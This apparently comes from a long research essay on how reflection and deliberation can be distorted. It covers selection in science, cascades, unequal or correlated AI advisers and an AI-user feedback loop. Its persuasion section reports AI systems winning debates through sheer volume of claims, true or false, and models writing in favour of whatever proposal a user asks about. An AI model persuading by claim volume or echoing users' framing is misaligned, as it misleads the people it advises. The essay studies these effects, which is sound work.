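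The measures would also miss the effect of the alphabetical binder. Suppose one group starts at 0.55 and another at 0.45, and the same badly ordered binder lowers both by 0.1. The first group moves toward the middle and scores −0.1 for polarization, while the second moves toward its nearer extreme and scores +0.1. The average score is zero and the spread within each group is unchanged, even though both groups have shifted against the dam. Small scores therefore suggest that participants weren't just following one another, but don't establish that the reasons they weighed were a fair selection.

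The measures also cover only the people who came. Even careful random samples tend to include too few people who are young, less educated or least interested in the topic, though better recruitment can reduce that problem. A group's composition may also matter less than Sunstein feared. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, compared like-minded and mixed groups in a game about dividing money, and found that deliberation moderated people's preferences where one might have expected polarization. However, the game is very different from a moral argument.

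Some of those with the most at stake cannot take part in deliberation. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups that protested, went on strike and argued their own case. Chickens, of which people slaughter some 200 million a day, cannot do this. Future people cannot either, and a company could design digital minds that never complain. If a society mostly corrects the wrongs whose victims can speak up, the wrongs that remain after centuries of reflection will tend to be those whose victims cannot.

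### Which claims spread

Randomly selected citizens still depend on specialists for most of what they hear, and specialists teach their students methods as well as findings. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models how passing on methods in this way can make a field's research worse even when nobody cheats.

Their model has 100 laboratories. Each tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and can publish a new result only if it is positive. A laboratory has a power *W*, the chance that it detects a true hypothesis, and puts in an effort *e* between 1 and 100. Its chance of mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one is

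α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

At the start, power (*W*) is 0.8 and effort (*e*) is 75, so the false-positive rate (α) is 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, a laboratory correctly confirms 80 of the 100 true ones and wrongly confirms 45 of the 900 false ones. That makes 125 publishable results, of which 36 per cent are false. A laboratory with the same power and minimal effort has an α of 67 per cent. It confirms the same 80 true hypotheses and 600 false ones, so 88 per cent of its results are false. It also works faster, and overall it publishes almost nine times as much.

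In a simulation by Smaldino and McElreath, one of the older laboratories closes after each round, and a laboratory with a strong publication record founds a new one that copies its methods with small random changes. When they held statistical power constant and let effort vary in this way for a million rounds, effort collapsed and false discoveries came to predominate. No laboratory changed its own methods to get ahead. Effort fell because careless laboratories published more and so founded more new ones.

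In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication did not keep effort from collapsing, even though laboratories could always publish their replications and one whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what it had gained from publishing. When half of all studies were replications, effort collapsed more slowly. With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average, but a few careless ones avoid being caught through luck. Those few have the best records of all, so they produce the most successors.

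Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. The pattern fits their model, but it fits equally well with researchers knowingly cutting corners for their careers. Smaldino and McElreath say that reality is probably a mix of the two.

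A long reflection would have to decide whom to appoint, invite and quote, though it presumably wouldn't count publications. If it favours moral philosophers who produce many striking arguments, those who work quickly will train most of the next generation. Replication can't even slow this process, because nobody can rerun an argument about fairness on a new sample. However, anyone can inspect a bad argument for its flaw, in a way that often isn't possible with a bad data set. The model also assumes that each hypothesis is true or false, but on some views of ethics, moral claims are neither.

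Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a case in which this kind of selection probably helped to kill people. In the 1970s cardiologists suspected that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard proposed the idea cautiously and warned that the drugs might be dangerous. His group tested whether patients on the drugs survived, which takes years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, tested whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks.

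Drug companies funded the second group. After Winkle noticed signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired an industry conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. His quick measure became the standard one, even for researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or possibly hundreds of thousands of people.

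Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth's views were the same before and after he worked with industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed them. But the money let him publish more and so reach more people.

Funding could still have biased these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a model in which it can't bias anyone. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments, one that works 50 per cent of the time and one that works 45 per cent. Each scientist tests whichever she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule on her own results and her neighbours'. The scientists use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better than it is. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs many trials.

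A company then pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method favours the worse treatment by more than three percentage points. A scientist who runs 75 trials a round and receives funding for another 100 becomes more than twice as likely to train a newcomer. This makes the field less likely to settle on the better treatment, and the effect grows as the company spends more. If everyone's methods are equally accurate to begin with, the company has no one to select and the effect disappears.

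Public money can make this worse. If an independent agency funds the most productive scientists, it will favour those who are productive because the company funded them. Holman and Bruner contrast this with an agency that ignores industry-funded trials when it judges which scientists are productive enough to support.

The companies wanted to sell drugs, but the result didn't require that motive. A public funder with no stake in the drugs who liked projects that finished within the year would also have preferred Morganroth to Lown. This can make such cases hard to identify afterwards. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, has found that industry-sponsored studies report favourable results more often than other studies do. Sponsors may have bought scientists, chosen honest ones for their methods, or done both, and the difference in results isn't enough to determine which.

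### Which groups grow

Selection can also work on everyone who holds a view, through how many children they have, how much they save or how keenly they teach. Suppose a tenth of a society thinks that distant generations matter as much as the present one, and that people with this view pass it on 5 per cent more often per round than everyone else passes on theirs. If *p* is the share who hold the view, the share in the next round is

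*p*′ = 1.05*p* / (1.05*p* + 1 − *p*)

This is the same as multiplying the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1.05 each round. The odds start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase, and 1.05⁹⁰ is about 81. So the view passes half the population after about 45 rounds and reaches nine tenths after about 90, without anyone exchanging an argument. If a round is a generation of 25 years, 90 rounds take 2,250 years, less than a quarter of the 10,000 years that MacAskill once imagined for the long reflection.

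The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes and that nobody changes their mind. Arguments could easily outweigh an advantage this small. If arguments persuade more than one holder in 21 to give up the view each round, and persuade nobody to adopt it, the view becomes less common. So weak selection matters most on questions where argument has reached a stalemate, as it has on many questions in moral philosophy.

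MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric growth", and first discuss it as a reason for hope. Most people would rather consume now than later. Those who care about others impartially have more reason to save, and perhaps to have more children, so in the long run people with their values might control most of the world's resources. A view can gain influence faster through growing wealth than by spreading through families. If a group starts with a tenth of all wealth and its wealth grows 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, it owns nine tenths after about 220 years.

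Patient people tend to save more, so their wealth and influence can grow over time. This is only a weak reason to hope that better views will prevail, because patient people may be selfish or hold a mistaken ideology. It might even be right to care less about the distant future, in which case selection favours a mistaken view. And if people make the most important decisions soon, patient groups won't have had time to grow.

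MacAskill and Moorhouse also list two ways in which selection could block a good outcome even if people would otherwise have agreed on one. First, some false beliefs could have more "memetic power" than true ones, so that they spread better from person to person. In the extreme case, merely considering an idea would make someone likely to adopt it, and holding it would then discourage her from ever giving it up. Second, evolutionary forces could settle humanity's future without humanity ever choosing it. Imagine that nearly every town would like its valley to stay wild. The few that build dams anyway attract industry, grow and found new towns that also build dams. Eventually most valleys have dams, although no assembly ever voted for that outcome and most people at the start would have voted against it. The essay covers both dangers in a few sentences and doesn't estimate how likely they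 are.

People living at the end of such a process would probably not complain about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that modern people hold whatever values history produced, so it is unsurprising that they see history as progress. They give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be justified, but they would probably feel it either way, so it is weak evidence that the change was for the better. If a society asked its citizens, after a thousand years of reflection, whether they were happy with where their values ended up, their approval would be weak evidence for the same reason.

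### When selection favours the truth

Selection doesn't have to work against good reasons, and a small change to the model of bad science reverses its result. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories put effort into theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. The share of a laboratory's hypotheses that are true rises from 1 per cent with minimal effort to nearly 25 per cent with great effort. The laboratories still compete only to publish positive results, and nobody replicates anything. Yet effort rises over time and false positives become rare, because a careful laboratory that reduces its effort picks worse hypotheses, finds more of them to be false and so has less to publish.

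Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses without any effort on their part does not work, because laboratories then have nothing to gain from effort and it collapses again. The good outcome is also not guaranteed, since a field that starts with too little effort still slides into bad science, which remains a stable state whatever the field's theories and methods.

There is also some evidence that good reasons have an advantage in real deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that standard measures of polarization may overlook this. The link is a correlation, and it varies with the definition of a good argument.

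*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a long reflection might do harm by suppressing competition, which can favour truth. For most of history, false beliefs harmed the people who held them. Tribes that misunderstood hunting went hungry, and later, armies that misread the world lost wars and firms that misjudged their customers went bankrupt. Ideas also spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, or expose doubters to stigma. A reflection that ended war, capped populations and delayed settling space would remove much of the penalty for being wrong but leave these other influences in place. People would still choose deliberately among ideas, but the author fears that social pressures would overwhelm that choice.

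The essay adds that without economic growth, one person can gain only if another loses. People would then put their energy into claiming larger shares, and moral arguments would help them do so. The arguments that spread would be those that showed why their authors deserved more.

One objection is that war and commerce test beliefs about the physical world, and a society with terrible values can still build excellent bridges. The author replies that some moral questions depend on facts, such as what happens when people have more freedom, and that practical work trains habits of careful thought that people can then apply to ethics. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that competition selects for better values. War favours values that help a society win, whether or not they are good. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, fierce competition made laboratories' methods worse. Stewart and Plotkin's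 model differs because getting closer to the truth also helped a laboratory to publish, and it is hard to say what would connect truth to success in this way for a moral claim.

The plan the essay criticises may also be harsher than the one its advocates propose. The essay acknowledges that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, and a society that postponed only irreversible steps while it reflected could keep its firms, elections and rival schools of thought.

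To test values without rewarding conquest, MacAskill has suggested letting people move freely between societies and seeing where they go. If many leave one society for another, this is at least some evidence that the second is better for them. The essay's objection is that a society can be pleasant because it lives at others' expense. A society that raises few children and relies on immigrants from one that raises many would look like the winner, although it could not exist without the other. Migration also reflects only the judgement of people able to move, which leaves out animals and everyone not yet born.

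## What happens when AI advisers are unequal, or all alike?

Animals and people not yet born cannot argue their own case, so someone else has to do it for them. In a long reflection, that person would probably have an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that people consult to find, understand, weigh or formulate arguments. The success of their case, like everyone else's, would then depend partly on how good the adviser was. If one camp has a better adviser, its view can gain support without having better reasons. Giving everyone the same adviser removes that advantage, but then everyone may make the same mistakes.

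### What a better adviser can do

Suppose there are 20 sound arguments for the dam and 20 against, all of equal weight, and nobody knows all 40. The supporters' adviser finds 18 of theirs, while the opponents' adviser finds 12. A panel that fairly weighs everything it hears would find the balance 60 to 40 in favour of the dam. If it heard all 40 arguments, the balance would be 50 to 50, and if the camps swapped advisers, it would be 60 to 40 against. Nobody is trying to mislead the panel, so this is agentless distortion as long as nobody assigned the advisers to help one side.

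The panel could correct for the difference if it knew what share of the arguments each adviser finds. If one adviser finds 90% and returns 18, and the other finds 60% and returns 12, the panel can infer a total of 20 in both cases. But a panel would rarely know these rates, and even if it did, it would learn only how many arguments were missing, not what they were. The example overstates the problem if both advisers find the weightiest arguments first, because the supporters' six extra arguments would then add little, but it understates the problem if one of the missing arguments would have settled the question.

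A better adviser also helps people find flaws in the other side's arguments. Suppose each camp adds ten flawed arguments that look sound. The supporters' adviser exposes nine of the opponents' ten, while the opponents' adviser exposes only six of the supporters'. The panel then has 22 seemingly sound arguments for the dam and 13 against, so the share in favour rises to 63 per cent.

A faster adviser can also help a camp by letting it put its case first. Going first matters if the council's early decisions bind its later ones, or if people interpret what they hear later using principles they have already adopted. Otherwise, a lead of a few weeks would matter little over centuries.

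### Who has a good adviser

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey (2026). Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 34 per cent among people aged 30 to 49 and 7 per cent among those aged 65 and over. The retired anglers, who had the advantage when the town met on weekday mornings, would be among the least likely to bring an AI adviser. Use also rises with education. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 Brookings Institution analysis in which 57 per cent of Americans, and 67 per cent of those with a degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes.

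These surveys count users, so someone who pays for the strongest model counts the same as someone on a free plan. They also don't show that heavier AI users argue better.

The language people write in can also affect the advice they get. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested 66 models on Swiss political questions. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98 per cent of the time, while one Mistral model did so only 50 per cent of the time. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. People on opposite sides of such a dispute could therefore consult the same model and each be told that their own country was right.

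Developers have also held back some of their most capable systems. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos 5, and Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The companies did this for safety, and these cases aren't evidence that unequal access has affected public debate, since skill at breaking into computers wouldn't help anyone argue in one. But a developer could hold back a system that was unusually good at moral argument, perhaps for equally good reasons, and the few people with access would have an advantage over everyone else.

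### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how large such an advantage could be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

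| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

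The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

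This makes the dam example look optimistic, because that panel heard only sound arguments and weighed them fairly. If real audiences respond to the number of claims, true or not, an adviser that produces more of them could tilt a debate further than 60 to 40. Limiting how much each side can say, for example to ten arguments, would help, although the better adviser might still choose a stronger ten.

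The experiments compared AI with people, not a strong AI with a weak one, and no opponent was there to reply. Two camps with similar AI advisers might cancel each other out. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A long reflection would give the effect of one persuasive conversation plenty of time to fade, but people could have thousands more in that time, and nobody has tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

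### One adviser for everyone

If both camps in the dam debate had the better adviser, each would find 18 arguments and the balance would return to 50 to 50. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when everyone can use the same persuasive systems, the companies that build them can tilt a contest by deciding which positions those systems will argue for. Errors that all the users share can also tilt a contest, even if no company makes such a decision.

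Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate how high the river will rise in the next great flood. If their errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, and most of the error cancels when the town takes the average. If they all rely on an AI system that underestimates rainfall, they all guess too low and averaging doesn't help. Most real cases lie in between. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is then

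σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For independent people *r* is zero and this is just σ²/*n*. The effective number of independent judgments is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. A million people with the same correlation would also count as about 10.

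A shared adviser may still be worth having if it makes everyone more accurate. Suppose the residents' errors would otherwise be independent and the adviser raises their correlation to 0.1. The adviser would then have to cut each person's typical error tenfold for the town's average to stay as accurate as before. But people who read the same newspapers already make similar errors. If the adviser raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1, cutting the typical error by just under 30 per cent would be enough. So whether a shared adviser helps depends on how good it is and how alike people's errors already were.

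The formula also assumes there is a right answer to measure errors against. The river will reach a definite height, but there may be no fact about whether a graveyard matters more than dry houses. On a question like that, *r* can only measure how alike people's judgments are. High similarity would still be worrying in a long reflection, since a million people who think alike will explore few possibilities.

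### Many advisers with the same errors

A society could try to avoid this by consulting several AI systems from different companies, but at present these systems often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

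Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better advisers may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they make. Some of the overlap could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer or from mistakes in the answer key. The 60 per cent figure is also not the *r* in the formula, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong.

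*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated *r*, the average correlation between models' errors, for nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *r* was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent.

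All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A user who found all nine unanimous would still have been misled about one time in eleven. People's errors overlapped too, but less, and Kohli puts the effective number of independent human judges on this task at 5.8. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that even a different kind of model may not help much. The median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of the 83 confident errors made by Jev, a grading model.

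For a deliberating society, the worst result might be an argument that every adviser leaves out. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed their top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, fewer than one in a hundred would have been rejected by every firm. Some of those applicants presumably deserved to be rejected, and some arguments deserve to be left out. But an unfamiliar moral argument could be left out in the same way, and the public would never be able to judge it.

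### Shared political leanings

Models can also lean the same way on political questions with no agreed answer. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 issues with thousands of requests for writing help from real chatbot conversations to make prompts, such as a request for a blog post about AI regulation. It then classified each response on a scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. Even when the prompt didn't ask for a stance, each of the eight models kept to a single stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70 per cent of the issues. That stance was often neutral, but GPT-4o-mini leaned consistently to one side on 111 issues.

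The models' leanings were also very similar. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of stances) to 1 (nothing in common), no pair of models averaged more than 0.02 apart. The largest differences were on Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable than the others. The 2026 version of *IssueBench* covers ten models from six families and again finds very similar biases. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

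This could have happened without anyone intending it. The 2025 version mentions that models may support same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it, though the data can't establish the cause. Some of the agreement is also welcome, since few people want an adviser to be neutral about domestic violence.

Newer studies find less uniformity. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench for the Swedish election of September 2026 and tested six models on 107 policy proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, but ChatGPT's model usually wrote balanced text, and Grok was more conservative on migration, crime and gender. Alali and colleagues also found models taking opposite sides on several issues. Even when models share a lean,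 it can depend on how researchers measure it. The models that Barmettler tested leaned left on a questionnaire but came closest to the centrist parties when they were asked to vote on actual Swiss referendums.

The Swedish results also show a subtler tendency shared by all six models, none of which wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals would move the law in opposite directions. Some of the supposedly neutral prompts asked why Sweden *should* do something, which may explain part of this. But if advisers tend to support whatever proposal a user asks them to write about, the people who word the town's proposals gain an advantage, even if they don't want it.

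These studies measure what models write rather than what their readers come to believe. However, in a test called DeliberationBench, six models moved users' opinions in similar ways. A shared lean would be easy to miss. If an experimenter gave half the dam panels one adviser and half another, and both advisers leaned against the dam, the two groups would vote alike and the advice would look harmless. To find the lean, the experimenter would need some panels with no AI adviser, or with one that leaned differently. Even that comparison might become harder over time if models learn from users who have already taken their advice.

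### Advisers chosen for agreement

People may also end up with different advisers because each chooses one that already agrees with them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to politicians, who pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Someone might likewise ask an AI adviser to reflect for the equivalent of a million years on condition that it never questions her religion or her environmentalism. They add that advisers with different training and personalities could lead people who started out very similar to quite different views. They offer these as possibilities and give no evidence about how people choose AI advisers today.

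Letting people choose advisers that agree with them might even increase the effective number of independent judgments. Suppose the 1,000 residents split into two equal camps with different advisers, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each camp and zero between them. The effective number of independent judgments rises from about 10 to about 20, because the two camps' errors partly cancel. But the town benefits only if it pools both camps' views. Someone who listens only to her own camp still has about 10 independent judgments, and since she chose her adviser because it agreed with her, its agreement gives her little reason to become more confident.

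### AI as an equaliser

There is also evidence that AI advisers could make deliberation fairer and better informed. In the persuasion experiments, elite debaters moved opinions 3.6 points further than random members of the public, but the AI moved them further than either group. If the anglers' leader is a poor speaker and her opponent is a champion debater, letting both use the same AI could remove most of her disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap and widely available AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They did not test this, because their AI persuaded people directly instead of advising human speakers.

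AI can also teach people about the question. A study by Luettgau and co-authors (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. That is useful for anyone who finds searching difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes or slips in reasoning, which good advisers could correct. If so, people with different advisers would come to agree more, and for good reasons.

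The outcome depends largely on how accurate the advisers are. In the persuasion experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, and others made far less accurate ones.

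## How do feedback loops turn small errors into settled beliefs?

Companies train new AI advisers on text and ratings from people, many of whom have already taken advice from earlier systems. If those people repeat an earlier system's mistake, their text and ratings can look like independent confirmation of it. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output comes back as input. People can also create one without AI by treating an opinion's popularity as evidence for it.

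### Following the crowd

Suppose the residents declare for or against the dam one at a time, in public. Each has looked into the question privately, with a two-in-three chance of finding the right answer. The first two residents announce what they found. If they agree, the third should join them even if she found the opposite, because two findings outweigh one. The others then can't tell from her declaration what she found, so the fourth resident is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after him.

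This is an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy those who went before. A cascade starts if the first two residents agree, and they are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. Otherwise their findings cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The town therefore ends up in a mistaken cascade one time in five, however many residents it has. If a thousand residents had voted by secret ballot, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

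A cascade is easy to break if people understand it. The town's consensus rests on two findings, so a public report with equally strong evidence against it would be enough to make later residents rely on their own findings again. But someone who mistakes 998 copied declarations for 998 separate findings would need far more evidence to change her mind.

### Parallel worlds

Experimenters can test whether a popular opinion would win again if history were rerun by starting several separate groups from the same point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds",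 where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. When the researchers ran the experiment again with the songs sorted by popularity, inequality and unpredictability both increased.

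Taste in songs is not much like moral or political judgement, so Macy, Deri and colleagues tried the same design with political opinions (*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, 2019). They wrote 20 statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers and licensed jurors, and asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed. People answered independently in two of ten worlds, and in the other eight they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

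In the independent worlds, where people could not see the parties' positions, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. When people could see those positions, the average gap between the parties rose from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with their party, and from 8 to 21 among the rest. But which party took which side was close to random. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about genetic information and most Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the positions were reversed in two others.

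The first ten people to respond had a lot of influence. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the independent worlds was a weaker predictor, though the paper gives its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

Chance early movers tilt different worlds in different directions, unlike the alphabetical binder, which tilted every panel the same way. An average over many worlds might therefore show no tilt, even if nearly every world ended up far from the view people would have reached independently. To see the distortion, an experimenter would have to compare worlds whose first speakers happened to be in favour with worlds where they happened to be against. A civilisation has only one history, so it would get one of these outcomes, and its people would probably find good reasons for it afterwards.

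A second experiment by Macy and colleagues gives one reason for optimism. In it, 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would favour each statement. Before predicting, they had to choose the most plausible explanation for their party's position. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but that influence weakened, and 38 per cent of predictions went against the trend. Results from the independent worlds now predicted the outcome better than the first ten people's answers did (0.69 against 0.42). Macy and colleagues think the explanation task drew people's attention to the content of the statements. Deliberation would presumably do this more thoroughly.

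Some early errors fade. When the sociologist van de Rijt reanalysed the music data, he found that the eight worlds were converging on the choices of independent listeners. The political worlds studied by Macy and colleagues showed no such convergence, perhaps because participants saw only which party was ahead. This changes only after enough people in a row have gone against the leading party. A download count changes a little with every choice, so listeners who prefer a neglected song gradually push it up. A society that publishes exact counts may therefore recover from a bad start more easily than one that reports only what the majority thinks. Macy and colleagues add that their worlds might also have converged if the experiment had gone on longer.

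### When an AI learns from its own users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) add an AI to the loop. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a belief has become dominant and persistent while its rivals have dwindled or vanished. Their model has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all want to know some quantity. Let it be the height of the next great flood. Each round works as follows:

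1. Each resident takes a noisy measurement. After *t* rounds, her private estimate is the average of her *t* measurements. Her confidence in it is *t*/σ², where σ² is the variance of a single measurement.
2. She combines her private estimate with the AI's latest report, weighting each by its confidence. First, though, she multiplies the AI's stated confidence by λ₂, her trust in the AI.
3. She reports the combined estimate to the AI. It multiplies each resident's confidence by λ₁, its trust in people, combines all the reports in the same way and announces the result.

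The "trust matrix" **W** records how much each agent trusts every other. With three residents, it looks like this:

| | AI | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's trust in | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| A's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If **p** lists everyone's confidence from their own measurements and **q** lists the confidence they report, then

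**q**ₜ₊₁ = **p**ₜ₊₁ + **Wq**ₜ

The mistake happens in the second step, when the resident treats the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains what she told the AI earlier. She counts her own measurements twice. The AI then adopts her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else, and in the next round they all count it again.

Suppose every resident holds one unit of confidence. The AI multiplies each unit by λ₁ and adds up the *N* − 1 results, and each resident then multiplies the total by λ₂. One unit has come back as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. With 100 residents and one AI (*N* = 101), a small difference in trust decides whether this echo fades or grows:

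| Size of the echo | Trust of 0.09 each way | Trust of 0.11 each way |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 trip round the loop | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| After 10 trips | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| After 50 trips | 0.00003 | about 13,800 |

New measurements add to confidence at a steady rate, so an echo that grows by a fifth on every trip eventually swamps them. Qiu and colleagues prove that if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth with probability 1. If it is greater than 1, the probability of this is zero, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. (As printed, the theorem refers to the private estimates, but those would approach the truth in any case, because each averages more and more measurements. The proof is about the combined estimates.)

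"Wrong" here only means "not exactly right". When trust is 0.11, the locked-in estimate is a weighted average of everyone's early measurements, and its typical error is 2 to 3 per cent of that of a single measurement. If one measurement is usually off by a metre, the town's estimate is usually off by two or three centimetres, which is a very small drawback of pooling everyone's evidence.

The danger is much greater if the early measurements share an error. Say each round is a year, and the first ten years are so dry that everyone's readings are half a metre too low. Those ten years get about 61 per cent of the weight in the locked-in estimate, which will stay about 30 centimetres too low however many normal years follow. With trust at 0.09, their weight would shrink toward zero over time. So above the threshold, a town's permanent belief about floods depends on the order of wet and dry years,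 even though nobody has reasoned in bad faith.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's residents never notice the loop. Qiu and colleagues defend this assumption as a description of current practice, since users tend to see chatbots as objective third parties and developers treat users' ratings as though the AI had not influenced them. But once people know about the loop, they could remove it by telling the AI only what they had found before consulting it. They could also trust the AI less. If the residents and the AI lowered their trust from 0.11 to 0.09 after 50 trips, the echo would shrink back to its original size in about 45 more trips. In the model, a belief is therefore irreversible only while trust stays above the threshold.

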